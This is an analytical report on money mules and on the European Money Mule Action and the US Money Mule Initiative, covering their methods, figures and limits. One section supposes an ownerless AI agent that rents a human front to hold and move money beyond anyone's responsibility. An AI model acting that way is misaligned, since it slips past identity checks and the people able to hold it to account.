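# The European Money Mule Action and the US Money Mule Initiative: what a decade of crackdowns achieved

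## What money mules do and why police target them

A money mule receives criminal proceeds, usually in a bank account, and passes them on. A recruiter, whom police also call a "herder" or "organiser", finds mules and directs them for a criminal group. Most organised fraud relies on mules, according to the UK government's *Money mule and financial exploitation action plan* (2024), which cites an estimate by Britain's National Crime Agency that mules launder more than £10 billion a year in the UK. Police have responded with recurring campaigns. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has coordinated the European Money Mule Action (EMMA) since 2016, and the US Justice Department has run the Money Mule Initiative with other federal agencies since 2018.

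### One stolen payment, step by step

*Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention*, by the Dutch criminologists Leukfeldt and Kleemans (2019), draws on 14 police investigations from 2004 to 2014 to describe how thieves use phishing and malware to steal from bank accounts. In a typical phishing case, the victim opens an email that seems to come from a bank and types login details into a copy of the bank's website. A caller posing as a bank employee then asks for a security code, supposedly to finish an update. With that code, the thieves can transfer money from the victim's account to a mule's, so the bank's records lead investigators only as far as the mule.

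The mule normally has an account in the victim's own country. *Organized Financial Cybercrime* (Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues, 2020) explains that banks compare payments with a customer's usual pattern and stop odd transfers abroad. A group that robs Dutch accounts therefore needs mules with Dutch accounts.

The money then has to move before the bank can recall it. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, sets the median wait before the first onward transfer at three minutes, based on a real case. The Dutch groups withdrew cash as fast as they could, and many of their mules had simply handed over a bank card and PIN. Cash can then go through a money-transfer office to a second mule abroad. Other mules buy bitcoin or goods. The FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the US agency that insures bank deposits, also lists gift cards and transfers through further accounts.

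Some mules carry the money by hand. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* (2024) describes five people charged as couriers. They allegedly collected cash from elderly victims at home and took it to accomplices, who sent it to the Dominican Republic. The core members, who plan the thefts, are at the far end of the chain. Leukfeldt and colleagues found that these members mostly want cash, even when the proceeds started out as digital money.

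Who loses when the fraud comes to light depends on the law. In the United States a rule called Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly, and many banks refund everything. Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2012), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, worked out the consequences for a theft of $9,000 in which the mule keeps a tenth:

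| | Before discovery | After discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The bank refunds the victim and reverses the payment into the mule's account, where only the $900 commission is left. The mule owes the rest, so in principle the loss falls on the mule. But mules tend to be poor, and the bank may not recover it all. In an earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley thought it reasonable to assume that banks recover about 30 per cent of what mules owe, based on a figure for fraudulent cheques. If a bank recovered only 30 per cent of this payment, it would lose about $6,300, and the last column of the table would change considerably.

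Regulation E also does little for someone tricked into making a transfer, because that customer authorised it. For such cases, the UK government announced a rule requiring the firm that received the money to pay half the victim's reimbursement, which gives banks a direct reason to look for mules among their own customers.

A mule's debt can be much smaller than the theft. NL Times (2026) reported that a Dutch court ordered a man from Alkmaar to repay the €5,010 that had passed through his account, from a phone scam that took about €569,000. Other penalties can be worse. Knowing mules in Britain face up to 14 years in prison, and a marker on a database that banks share can cause them to lose their accounts or be refused a mortgage or phone contract. Core members risk less at this stage. They could lose the money if the mule keeps it or the bank freezes it in time.

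Mules earn fairly little for this, and sometimes nothing. A Dutch police officer who answered a fake job advertisement was offered a 5 per cent commission, €473, for forwarding the rest of a €9,447 payment to Russia. One Dutch mule told a friend that lending out a bank card would bring in €800 or €900. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study of mules' own accounts commissioned by Britain's Home Office, reports that one participant was paid £500 for moving £2,000. Another moved £300,000 in one go and turned down the payment offered.

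### What mules know, and what prosecutors do about it

Jeffreson and colleagues use an FBI scale to classify mules by how much they know. Unwitting mules do not know they are breaking the law. Witting mules ignore obvious signs, or suspect the truth and carry on. Complicit mules know the money is criminal and move it anyway.

One unwitting mule in the British study thought the job was translation. It came with an hourly wage and a commission on payments of £50 to £60, which the mule passed on to a "manager". The Alkmaar defendant admitted realising within an hour that something was wrong. Other mules know what they are doing. US Department of Justice lawyers charged two men who allegedly opened accounts to receive more than $4.5 million from business email fraud and romance scams, and kept a share.

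It is hard to say how many mules knew what they were involved in, and how much they knew, because the evidence is mostly what they tell the police. Of the 211 mules whom Dutch officers questioned, 112 admitted helping. Thirty-one of those said they wanted easy money, and 30 said they had believed the transfer was legitimate. Leukfeldt and Kleemans had to take these statements largely at face value, although suspects have a reason to plead ignorance. In the British interviews, by contrast, all nine mules who agreed to talk were unwitting.

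US prosecutors charge people who help fraudsters intentionally. Agencies send a warning letter to people who may not have understood what they were doing, telling them that their transfers are helping a fraud and what could happen if they continue. In the round that ended in spring 2024, agencies served about 2,970 letters and charged just over 20 people. Letters are more common partly out of fairness, since many unwitting mules are themselves victims of a romance scam or a fake job offer, and partly because guilt is difficult to prove. A British officer told Jeffreson and colleagues that police use a similar "cease and desist" notice when they know that someone moved criminal money but are unsure how responsible that person was. People who continue after such a warning will find it hard to claim that they didn't know.

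The FBI's *Money Mules*, a public notice from 2021, warns, however, that even unwitting mules can face prison, and the IRS (2024), the US tax authority, gave taxpayers a similar warning. Banks may also act against customers without asking what they knew. One British participant lost an account after a single transfer, and the bank gave no explanation.

### The case for going after mules

Europol and its partners announced the first European sweep in February 2016, arguing in a statement carried by the news site Finextra that mules let criminals reach stolen money without revealing who they are. Police also target mules because a criminal group's core members may be abroad, while the mule has a verified name and an account in the country where the victim complained.

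Florêncio and Herley gave an economic argument for why thieves need mules. If a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, any dishonest customer could move savings to a second account, report a theft and collect a refund under Regulation E. Banks therefore make sure that they can reverse transfers which need only a password. Irreversible payments, such as a Western Union transfer, require the sender to appear in person, show identification and sign. A thief with a stolen password cannot do any of this and needs a mule, who Florêncio and Herley say "accepts a bad transfer and initiates a good one".

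The supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, may therefore limit how much thieves can take. Florêncio and Herley supported this with evidence on the price and number of stolen bank logins. Sellers on underground markets offered logins for at most 5 per cent of the account balance, and in one report offered logins to $10 million for $500. They would have charged more if the accounts were easy to empty. Researchers who watched a single network of infected computers, Torpig, found 8,310 stolen bank logins in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them handle one transfer, so emptying every account that Torpig exposed would have taken some 300,000 mules a year. If there are too few mules to empty the accounts already exposed, making passwords harder to steal might not reduce losses at all. The 2010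 paper concluded that the only effective remedy was to make mules harder to recruit.

The price evidence is weaker than it looks, because the figures are asking prices and the two researchers knew of no study that had observed a completed sale. In 2009 they had proposed another explanation, that cheats on these markets drive down all prices. They also said that banks' own fraud detection might be the bottleneck, and they limited their claims to US consumer accounts.

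Later work on other kinds of online crime supports the same conclusion. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) summarises research that found accounts and web traffic were cheap and plentiful, while ways of cashing out were scarce and slow to grow. Its leading example, however, is the spam trade, where most sales cleared through a handful of banks, which are much harder to replace than a few hundred people with current accounts.

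### The objection that mules are cheap to replace

In March 2019 the National Crime Agency moved to freeze 95 bank accounts, most of them held by overseas students. Anton Moiseienko, an analyst at the British security think tank RUSI, then noted in *Whack-a-Mule* that mules are easy to replace and that one officer had likened closing their accounts to a game. He still thought the effort had some value. Criminals complain about incompetent and unreliable mules, so losing a good one sets them back, but nobody had measured by how much. He thought recruiters were a better target but harder to reach.

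Considerable evidence suggests that mules are plentiful. The Dutch networks often used hundreds each, and seven of the mules who confessed had offered their services without being recruited. *Cyber Slavery Infrastructures* (2025) reports that Indian authorities identified 376,386 mule accounts between May 2023 and July 2024 in the first layer of the money trail alone. In *Proceeds of fraud*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority described the ease of cashing out through mule accounts as a continuing problem. None of this evidence shows how quickly a group recovers after losing its mules. *PixSim* draws a replacement from a reserve whenever a bank blocks a mule, but that rule is built into the simulation and is not evidence about real recruiters.

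Mules can be both scarce and replaceable. A group that needs a new mule for almost every theft may be constantly short of them, even if each one costs little to find. Settling the dispute requires knowing whether recruiters replace lost mules within days at the same price, or have to pay more and accept worse people. If Krebs was right that most mules handle a single transfer, police who arrest one months later are removing someone the group had already finished with, and the arrest makes recruitment harder only if it deters other candidates.

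### A possible new customer for mules

The same question arises for an ownerless AI agent, an AI system that acts and pays its own running costs with no person or company responsible for it. Such an agent could not open an ordinary bank account in its own name. US banks, for instance, ask for a government identity document, a Social Security number and usually a visit to a branch. The agent might instead rent a human front, a person who lends a name, account or identity so that someone or something else can hold and move money. Florêncio and Herley described thieves doing much the same when they enlist a "human proxy" who already has an account. The campaigns against mules are the nearest available evidence on whether authorities can cut off that kind of help, because in both cases they can reach the account holder but perhaps not whoever is using the account. The comparison is imperfect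 because an agent's money need not be stolen, and then no victim would raise the alarm.

### What a crackdown can change

The easiest result to report is the number of mules identified, meaning the people police and banks flag during an operation, whether or not police arrest them. That number goes up when more countries take part or banks get better at detection, even if the amount of muling stays the same.

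A mule who makes no further transfers after receiving a letter may have already stopped before it arrived. In the British survey, 36 per cent of muling activities happened only once, and some interviewees stopped because the recruiter never called again. Crediting the letter would require comparing mules who received one with similar mules who did not.

Mule supply is the number of people whose accounts criminals can use at a given time, including those who would replace anyone removed. It matters most to how much money is stolen, but nobody can count it directly. If supply shrank, recruiters would probably have to offer more for an account or spend longer finding one, and thieves would probably leave more of the victims' accounts they had broken into untouched.

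## The European Money Mule Action since 2016

EMMA began as a trial from 22 to 26 February 2016. Police in eight European countries, with support from Moldova and others, acted together against money mules for the first time. According to Wired-Gov's *Europe-wide action targets money mule schemes* (2016), they identified nearly 700 mules with help from more than 70 banks, interviewed 198 suspects and arrested 81 people. The organisers took the idea from the Netherlands, where the authorities had run a similar programme for some years.

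Eight more editions followed. The ninth, in 2023, had phases in June, October and November and involved 2,822 banks and other financial institutions. The totals announced for all nine add up to about 49,300 identified mules and just over 6,500 arrests. Europol and its partners appear to have published no totals since.

### How an edition works

EMMA is part of EMPACT, a programme in which EU countries agree on the most serious criminal threats and plan joint operations against them. The Netherlands leads EMMA. Europol set it up with Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, and the European Banking Federation, the banks' trade association. Europol coordinates the operation, while national police forces investigate and make the arrests.

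Europol's *European Money Mule Action leads to 1 803 arrests* (2021) explains how banks and police share information. Banks report suspicious payments to the police in their own country, and the police can also ask banks to look into leads the police already have. Officers combine this information to work out which accounts belong to the same laundering network, then decide case by case whether to arrest a mule, search a house, seize money or only ask questions.

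Europol looks for links that a single country would miss. Suppose a Slovenian company pays a forged invoice into an account in Spain. Slovenian police know the victim and Spanish police can find the account holder, but both may be unaware that the account holder also received money from a victim in Austria. During the five-day editions of 2016 and 2017, Europol ran a command post where staff checked incoming data against its databases. In 2017 Eurojust ran a second centre, according to the Spanish Banking Association's *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week* (2017). One of its jobs was to speed up European Investigation Orders, which let a judge or prosecutor in one EU country have evidence gathered in another.

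The list of private partners has grown well beyond banks. In 2023 it included Western Union, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the identity verification company Fourthline and the travel site Tripadvisor. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* (2023) noted that fake holiday rentals were among the frauds whose proceeds the mules were moving.

Countries differ greatly in how their police deal with the mules they find. In 2023 Australian police charged 18 people and served warning letters on another 70 suspected mules. They chose their targets partly from intelligence gathered during the previous year's edition, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Eighteen Australians arrested, millions in stolen cash returned to victims* (2023).

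The Slovenian Police (2023) identified 254 mules in the same edition but arrested only two people. They interviewed 49 suspects, searched eight houses, sent 35 requests for legal assistance to other countries and issued 17 European Investigation Orders. Much of the work was asking foreign authorities for help, because most of the cases involved mules abroad who had received money stolen from Slovenian people and companies.

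### The #DontBeAMule campaign

Europol and its partners usually announce an edition's results on the day they launch a publicity campaign, so that news of the arrests also spreads the warning. The first campaign had infographics in six languages, and by 2022 the material was available in 26. The slogan #DontBeAMule was in use by the second edition, in November 2016, as the headline of EU Reporter's *#DontBeAMule* (2016) shows. National police forces and banks distribute the material for about a week, sometimes under a local name such as #NoSeasMula in Spain.

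The campaign explains how recruiters approach people and which requests should arouse suspicion, such as an online love interest asking for help moving money. It advises anyone already involved to stop making transfers and tell the bank and the police. It also lists the legal and financial penalties mules face. In 2020 the partners added a warning that criminals may threaten or physically attack mules who stop cooperating (European Banking Federation, *422 arrested and 4,031 money mules identified in global crackdown*, 2020).

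The campaign needs to inform people who would never knowingly launder money and deter those tempted by the commission. Europol tells both groups that ignorance is no legal excuse. The Slovenian police describe a narrower offence, in which the person knew that the money was criminal or should and could have known. Europol's blunter warning may deter more people, but it could also discourage duped mules from going to the police, because it tells them they have already committed a crime.

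The partners have announced how many languages the material is available in, but not how many people saw it or whether those people became less likely to lend out an account.

### Nine editions in figures

The table gives the totals that Europol and its partners announced for each edition. The totals for the fourth and fifth editions come from the European Banking Federation (2018) and its *More than 650 banks support global action against money laundering* (2019), and those for the eighth come from Europol's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022). A dash means the announcement gave no figure.

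| Edition | Dates | Countries | Banks | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Investigations opened | Money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA 1 | 22–26 Feb 2016 | 8, plus supporters | over 70 | about 700 | – | 81 | – | – |
| EMMA 2 | 14–18 Nov 2016 | 17 | 106 | 580 | – | 178 | – | – |
| EMMA 3 | 20–24 Nov 2017 | 26 | 257 | 766 | 59 | 159 | – | – |
| EMMA 4 | Sep–Nov 2018 | 30 | over 300 | 1,504 | 140 | 168 | 837 | €36.1m |
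| EMMA 5 | Sep–Nov 2019 | 31 | over 650 | 3,833 | 386 | 228 | 1,025 | €12.9m |
| EMMA 6 | Sep–Nov 2020 | 26 | over 500 | 4,031 | 227 | 422 | 1,529 | €33.5m |
| EMMA 7 | 15 Sep–30 Nov 2021 | 27 | about 400 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 2,503 | €67.5m |
| EMMA 8 | mid-Sep–end Nov 2022 | 25 | about 1,800 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 1,648 | €17.5m |
| EMMA 9 | Jun, Oct and Nov 2023 | 26 | 2,822 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 4,659 | about €32m |

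Some entries are less certain than they look. The bank totals for the second and third editions include other private partners. For those editions, the organisers published victims' losses, €23 million and almost €31 million, rather than the amount they had stopped. Partners also disagree on details. The Spanish Banking Association's *National Police, Civil Guard and AEB collaborate in the global action* (2019) gives the number of countries that year as 30, while the European Banking Federation gives 31. The Slovenian police date the 2023 edition from 15 September to 30 November and do not mention a June phase.

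It is also unclear how many of the people arrested were mules and how many were recruiters. The 2019 announcement counted 3,833 mules "alongside 386 money mule recruiters, of which 228 were arrested". The headline of The Sofia Globe's *Europol* (2019) treats the 228 as recruiters. A year later, The Brussels Times' *Worldwide crackdown on money laundering 'mules'* counted all 227 identified recruiters among the 422 people arrested, although the official announcement listed the two figures separately. Without a clear breakdown, readers cannot tell whether police were arresting mules, who are easy to replace, or the recruiters who replace them.

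None of the nine announcements gives the number of convictions. The 2023 headline mentioned "jail time" for 1,013 mules, but the text reported only arrests.

### What moves the totals

The number of identified mules rose from about 700 in the first edition to 10,759 in the ninth. The operation changed so much in between that this count is poor evidence of whether muling grew or the operation succeeded. A few ratios calculated from the announced totals help to show what was happening.

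| Edition | Mules per bank | Arrests per 100 mules | Reported transactions per mule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA 1 (Feb 2016) | 10 | 12 | – |
| EMMA 2 (Nov 2016) | 5 | 31 | – |
| EMMA 3 (2017) | 3 | 21 | 2.2 |
| EMMA 4 (2018) | 5 | 11 | 17.5 |
| EMMA 5 (2019) | 6 | 6 | 2.0 |
| EMMA 6 (2020) | 8 | 10 | 1.2 |
| EMMA 7 (2021) | 46 | 10 | 0.4 |
| EMMA 8 (2022) | 5 | 28 | 0.5 |
| EMMA 9 (2023) | 4 | 9 | 1.0 |

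The number of identified mules only doubled between 2017 and 2018, even though the operation grew from one week to three months and a few dozen more banks took part. Police had probably built up cases for months before each action week, so the early totals covered more than a week's work. The later totals may not cover exactly three months either. The 2020 announcement dates the operation to September to November but further down describes it as "yearlong".

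The oddest change in the series came in 2021, when identified mules rose to more than four and a half times the previous year's total, although about 100 fewer banks took part. In 2022 the number of banks more than quadrupled, but the number of identified mules fell by half. If these totals followed mule supply, the actual number of mules must have more than quadrupled and then halved within two years. Some of the increase may be real, because reported transactions also rose in 2021 and fell back in 2022, but they rose by only about 40 per cent.

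Changes in which countries took part might explain some of the jump. Germany is the only country listed as taking part in 2021 but not in 2020 or 2022. But it also took part in 2018 and 2019, when the totals for all countries were 1,504 and 3,833, so its presence alone does not explain a figure like 18,351. It seems more likely that one police force or bank supplied a large batch of names, or that the definition of a mule was looser. The published results have no breakdown by country that would settle the question.

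The 2021 figures suggest that "identified" covers several situations. Banks reported 7,000 fraudulent transactions that year, far fewer than the number of mules, so at least some mules had no reported transaction of their own. Several mules may have passed on the same money, or police may have found names through other investigations. Bulgaria's figures for the 2019 edition show the same pattern, with 61 mules and 39 transactions. In 2018, by contrast, there were more than 17 reported transactions for every mule. The 2018 and 2021 figures can't be used to identify a trend because the two editions counted so differently.

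The drop from 46 mules per bank in 2021 to 4 in 2023 more likely reflects a change in which banks were counted than a decline in mules. For example, if 400 large banks each know of ten mules, the total is 4,000. If 1,400 small banks then join and each knows of one, the total rises to 5,400 but the average falls from ten to three, even though no mules have stopped. Some of the institutions counted may not have reported anyone. The European Banking Federation said the 2,822 institutions in 2023 had collaborated with police, whereas EMPACT's 2023 factsheets list them as institutions "helped".

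Germany and France, the EU's two most populous countries, are not on the list of participating countries for 2022 or 2023, the last two editions. The operation also concentrates on mules who handle the proceeds of online fraud. In each of the first three editions, more than 90 per cent of reported transactions had a link to online crime, partly because EMMA belonged to a plan against payment fraud and the organisers were looking for such cases. That share therefore does not show that hardly any mules work for drug traffickers.

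Some mules may be counted twice in the totals. The Slovenian police investigated people who held accounts in other countries, and police in those countries may have reported the same people. Europol might remove these duplicates before it announces a total, but it does not say so in its announcements. The same person could also appear in two different years, so the sum of 49,300 is not a count of separate individuals. Eurojust's *European Money Mule Action (EMMA) week* (2018) gives a sum of this kind, over 2,000 mules found by the operation since 2016. The totals for the first three editions add up to 2,046.

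Arrest rates depend heavily on how each country treats mules. They ranged from 6 per 100 identified mules in 2019 to 31 in November 2016. Slovenia made two arrests in 2023, fewer than one per 100 identified mules, so the average could change a lot if different countries took part. The arrest counts are also probably incomplete, because the partners announce results within days of an edition's end, when many investigations are still open. In both 2018 and 2019 they described the arrests as the number "so far". In 2022 police made more arrests than they opened investigations. Some cases presumably had several suspects, and some arrests may have come from earlier investigations.

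Between 2022 and 2023, arrests fell by more than half, while identified mules rose by almost a quarter and new investigations nearly tripled. Whether the crackdown seems to have weakened or strengthened therefore depends on whether one looks at arrests or investigations.

A more important problem for deterrence is that police can identify mules without contacting them, and an operation cannot deter mules who do not know about it. In the first edition, police identified nearly 700 mules and interviewed 198 people. They identified 580 mules and interviewed 380 people in the second, and identified 766 and interviewed 409 in the third. The announcements of later editions do not include a total for interviews across all countries, so it is unclear how many of the 18,351 mules identified in 2021 heard from the police. In Slovenia in 2023, police identified 254 mules and interviewed 49 suspects.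 Banks may have closed the accounts of some mules whom police did not interview, and those mules would have noticed, but the organisers did not publish a figure for closures either.

The money that banks and police stopped is the closest figure in the table to a direct benefit, because a blocked transfer keeps a victim's savings from the thieves whether or not the mule regrets taking part. The sums announced for the six editions from 2018 to 2023 total about €200 million.

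That figure seems to include money that police recovered after a theft, since the Australian police counted the $2.6 million they returned to victims among the losses prevented in 2023. Banks also block suspicious payments all year round, and nobody has published an estimate of how much they would have stopped without EMMA. The amounts bear little relation to the number of mules identified. The 2018 edition stopped €36.1 million and identified 1,504 mules, while the 2022 edition stopped €17.5 million and identified 8,755. A few large payments between companies could explain such a difference.

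Even in 2021, the best year, the €67.5 million was less than 1 per cent of the £10 billion that the National Crime Agency estimates mules launder each year in Britain alone. OCCRP's *Global Operation Targets Money Mules* (2023) reported that the 2023 operation found losses of more than €100 million and prevented a further €32 million. The results in Slovenia were less favourable, where mules had received more than €13.6 million and the police stopped about €1.3 million.

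The totals are good evidence that police and banks in about 25 countries can find thousands of mules in a few months when they work together, but not that muling has fallen. To measure the supply of mules, the organisers would have to count in the same way every year, at the same banks, whether or not an operation was under way, and check how many of the previous year's mules had been replaced.

### What officials claimed, and what they said about recruiters

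Officials made large claims early. After the first edition, Koen Hermans, a Dutch official at Eurojust, called it "very successful" and said such cooperation could "effectively reduce crime in Europe". After the second, he said it would deter offenders. In 2019 Wim Mijs, then head of the European Banking Federation, said the campaign had "seen incredible results every year". They had evidence that more agencies and banks were working together and finding more people, but none of them compared fraud or muling before and after an edition.

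In a 2018 statement, Eurojust warned would-be mules that banks and police had become better at catching them. This may well be true, and the warning might deter people who hear it. Better detection would also have raised the number of mules identified.

In 2023 the partners made a more modest claim that was easier to defend. They described the exchange of information between countries as EMMA's main goal and said the operation had strengthened cooperation across borders. Australia, for example, used intelligence from the eighth edition to choose targets for the ninth. The operation probably did succeed by this measure. But better cooperation is only a means of reducing fraud, and the partners have not shown how much fraud it prevented beyond the transfers they stopped.

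The same organisations kept reporting that recruiters had found new approaches. In 2017 police reported romance scams and fake holiday bookings for the first time in the operation, along with more use of bitcoin. The partners said that recruiters were increasingly targeting students short of money in 2018 and people on dating sites in 2019. In 2020 they again described a shift towards social media. When Europol announced the 2023 results, it warned that criminal networks were still finding new ways to recruit, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

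During the 2023 edition, one EU country found that criminals were targeting refugees from Ukraine and forcing them to open accounts. Elsewhere, criminals posing as bank staff persuaded elderly people to open accounts. Some young mules received gift cards instead of transfers and used them to buy goods, which the criminals then resold. Investigators also reported that criminals were using AI to create false identities that could pass a bank's online checks. Awareness campaigns cannot prevent this, because criminals do not need to recruit a mule to open an account under a false identity.

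Some of these changes have simpler explanations than displacement, in which recruiters change their methods because the police have closed off the old ones. The war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with EMMA, created a large group of people who needed money and were new to their host countries. Recruiters probably moved to social media because their targets were there. The use of false identities looks more like a response to enforcement, though more to the banks' routine checks than to an annual sweep. The officials also gave no figures for these trends, and because new countries and companies join the operation every year, its participants will keep noticing things for the first time.

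New methods do not prove that the sweeps failed, either. Recruiters might have turned to refugees and pensioners because students had become harder to persuade. But the reports show that recruiters could still find people after eight years of operations, which is hard to reconcile with Hermans's hope in 2016 that the authorities would "put an end to the criminal activities at an early stage".

### After the ninth edition

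Europol and its partners announced the results of EMMA 9 in early December 2023. They do not seem to have announced a tenth edition in 2024, 2025 or 2026, although each earlier edition was publicized across Europe.

The evidence that EMMA did not run is stronger for 2025 than for 2024, for which there is only the missing announcement. EMPACT publishes yearly results for each of its plans, and EMMA used to produce most of the results under the plan against online fraud. In 2023 it accounted for 1,013 of that plan's 1,018 arrests and 4,659 of its 6,269 new investigations. The 2025 results list 11 arrests and 17 investigations under the same plan and do not mention EMMA. The separate plan against money laundering had 211 arrests, and its published highlights do not mention a mule sweep either. An edition on the old scale would have been hard to miss in totals this small. However, the countries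 that lead each plan supply the figures and may leave things out, so a smaller or unpublicised operation remains possible.

EMPACT reported a different kind of work for 2025. Investigators identified 747 accounts linked to investment fraud, and police arrested seven people and disrupted a service that supplied other criminals with phishing tools. About 5,000 people received training in investigating online fraud. European police may have moved from pursuing mules to pursuing the services that fraudsters share. The difference could also reflect what each country chose to report. Europol does not appear to have said that it ended EMMA, or why it might have.

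Police still pursue mules and run international sweeps. In April 2025, Eurojust (2025) announced action in Romania and Britain against a group that had recruited hundreds of mules. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) describes a much larger operation, First Light, aimed at fraud in general. Neither operation continues EMMA's count of mules, which ends in 2023. In that year's edition, police identified more recruiters and opened more investigations than in any earlier one.

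## The US Money Mule Initiative since 2018

In 2018, two years after the first EMMA, US federal agencies ran their own campaign against about 400 money mules. The next three campaigns took place at the same time as EMMA, and in 2019 and 2020 the two sides announced their results on the same day. The US total passed 600 mules in 2019 and reached 4,750 in 2021. The last campaign the Justice Department has announced ended in May 2024.

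The Justice Department's Consumer Protection Branch, a Civil Division office that could also bring criminal cases, coordinated the work with the FBI and the Postal Inspection Service. Three to six other federal agencies joined each year, including the Labor Department's inspector general, who investigates stolen unemployment benefits. Banks provided leads through suspicious activity reports, which they file with the US Treasury when they suspect a customer or transaction.

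The US total counts only people against whom an agency took some action, usually a letter, whereas EMMA's total counts identified mules. The US figure is therefore a better measure of how many mules a campaign reached, but it does not measure how many stopped moving money.

### Letters, civil orders and criminal charges

Warning letters and criminal charges are the two ends of a range of responses, with civil orders in between.

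The Justice Department described the 2019 letter as a warning that recipients could face prosecution if they went on "aiding and abetting fraud schemes". The 2020 letter also mentioned civil consequences. Agents sometimes deliver the letter during an interview and ask the mule to sign it.

Prosecutors can also use a signed letter as evidence. To convict someone under the main federal money-laundering law, they must prove that the defendant knew the money came from a crime. A mule can say that an online fiancé described the money as an inheritance, and a jury may believe it. That defence is much weaker if prosecutors can produce a dated letter in which the FBI explained where the money came from.

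The FBI gave Serena Lieu, a Californian, such a letter in May 2019. Agents had learned that a fraud victim near Dallas had wired $103,350 to an account she controlled. They told her she was moving the proceeds of fraud, and she signed the letter. According to the Justice Department's *Westminster Woman Charged in Federal Indictment Alleging She Acted as ‘Money Mule’*, she then received more than $1.8 million from victims between July 2019 and April 2021. A grand jury indicted her in February 2023, and she pleaded not guilty. The transfers the department singled out from the indictment began in July 2020, more than a year after she signed the letter.

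Even a signed letter does not prove what someone believed, because the victim of a romance scam may trust the scammer more than the FBI. Hoodline's *Castle Rock Romance Scam Mule Headed to Federal Prison* (2026) describes a Colorado woman, Kimball, whose friend warned her that her online partner was probably not real. Local police met with her twice and told her she might be committing a crime. A cryptocurrency platform and a bank flagged her transactions. In a plea agreement she signed in September 2025, she admitted that she had disregarded these warnings, deceived her banks and moved money she knew was connected with fraud. Prosecutors dropped most of the original charges in exchange.

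The government can seek a civil order when a mule will not stop but a criminal case would be slow or uncertain. Section 1345, a federal law, lets it ask a judge to order an end to a continuing fraud. Government lawyers do not have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and anyone who disobeys the order can be held in contempt of court. The Postal Inspection Service has its own administrative procedure, which it used 14 times in the 2020 campaign to require mules to stop. Agencies have used these powers sparingly. In 2021, 11 people faced civil or administrative action, and in 2023 there were 12 such actions.

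Money mules can face up to 20 years in prison for money laundering and 30 for bank fraud, according to a Justice Department booklet for the public. Actual sentences vary widely. Training slides published by NAPSA (2020), the US association for adult protective services, summarise a Texas case against 24 "money runners" in a scheme that took $300 million from more than 15,000 victims. All 24 pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received sentences ranging from probation to 20 years in prison. Mules who avoid prison can still owe large sums. *Missouri Woman Sentenced to 3 Years Probation*, from the housing department's watchdog (HUD OIG), reports that a judge also ordered the woman, a mule in a lottery scam, to repay $1.97 million.

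### Why agencies warn most mules

Proving what mules knew is difficult, and the NAPSA slides add that there are far too many mules to prosecute them all. The Justice Department's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) counts just over 700 defendants in all its elder-fraud cases, civil and criminal, in the year to June 2024. That year's mule campaign dealt with more than 3,000 people. If prosecutors had charged them all, they would have had about five times as many defendants, and juries might well have acquitted many of the mules.

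It would also have meant prosecuting victims. Someone in a romance scam may be sending the scammer their own savings as well as other people's money. A visit from an agent may be the first convincing sign that the relationship is fake, and it could prevent further losses for both the mule and the other victims.

Agencies also need mules to cooperate. On its *Money Mule Initiative* web page, the Justice Department asks mules not to forward any money they still have and to contact their bank and the police. People are probably more willing to do that if they don't expect to be arrested. In 2021 agencies obtained nearly $3.7 million through seizures and voluntary returns, but they did not say how much came from each.

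A letter is also much faster than a prosecution. The grand jury indicted Lieu almost four years after her FBI interview. If a letter persuades a mule to stop, it protects the next victim's money, which a conviction years later cannot do.

The drawback is that agents have to guess who was fooled. A complicit mule who pretends to have believed a story may get the same letter as someone who really did, and escape punishment for the first offence. The agencies still have the letter as evidence if that mule continues. They have not published any estimate of how often complicit mules escape punishment this way.

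### Six campaigns in figures

The table gives the totals from the Justice Department's announcements. The 2020 figures come from the national announcement, which the Secret Service also issued as *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against Approximately 2,300 Money Mules* (2020), and from a version that prosecutors in eastern Texas issued. The 2021 figures come from the department's *U.S. Law Enforcement Targets Fraud Facilitators, Doubling Last Year’s Enforcement*, and the 2023 figures from its *U.S. Law Enforcement Disrupts Networks Used to Transfer Fraud Proceeds* (2023). A dash means the department gave no figure.

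| Campaign | Mules acted against | Warning letters | Civil or administrative actions | People charged | Charged per 100 mules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 400 | – | – | about 10 | 2.5 |
| 2019 | over 600 | over 500 | – | over 30 | 5 |
| 2020 | about 2,300 | about 2,000 | 14 | over 35 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | about 4,750 | about 4,670 | 11 | over 30 | 0.6 |
| 2023 | over 4,000 | over 4,000 | 12 | over 25 | 0.6 |
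| 2024 | over 3,000 | about 2,970 | – | over 20 | 0.7 |

The number charged in 2018 is inferred from the department's statement that it tripled prosecutions in 2019. The agencies ran no campaign in 2022 because they moved from an autumn schedule to a spring one. The ratios are approximate because most of the totals are rounded or given as "over" some number.

The share of mules charged fell from about 5 per cent in 2019 to 0.6 per cent in 2021 and has hardly changed since. Prosecutors charged between 20 and 35 people in every campaign from 2019 onwards, while the number of letters rose from about 500 to more than 4,000, so the fall does not mean that prosecutors became much more lenient. The 2019 share was also unusually high, probably about twice that of the year before. Over all six campaigns, agencies acted against some 15,000 mules and prosecutors charged about 150 people, or about 1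 per cent.

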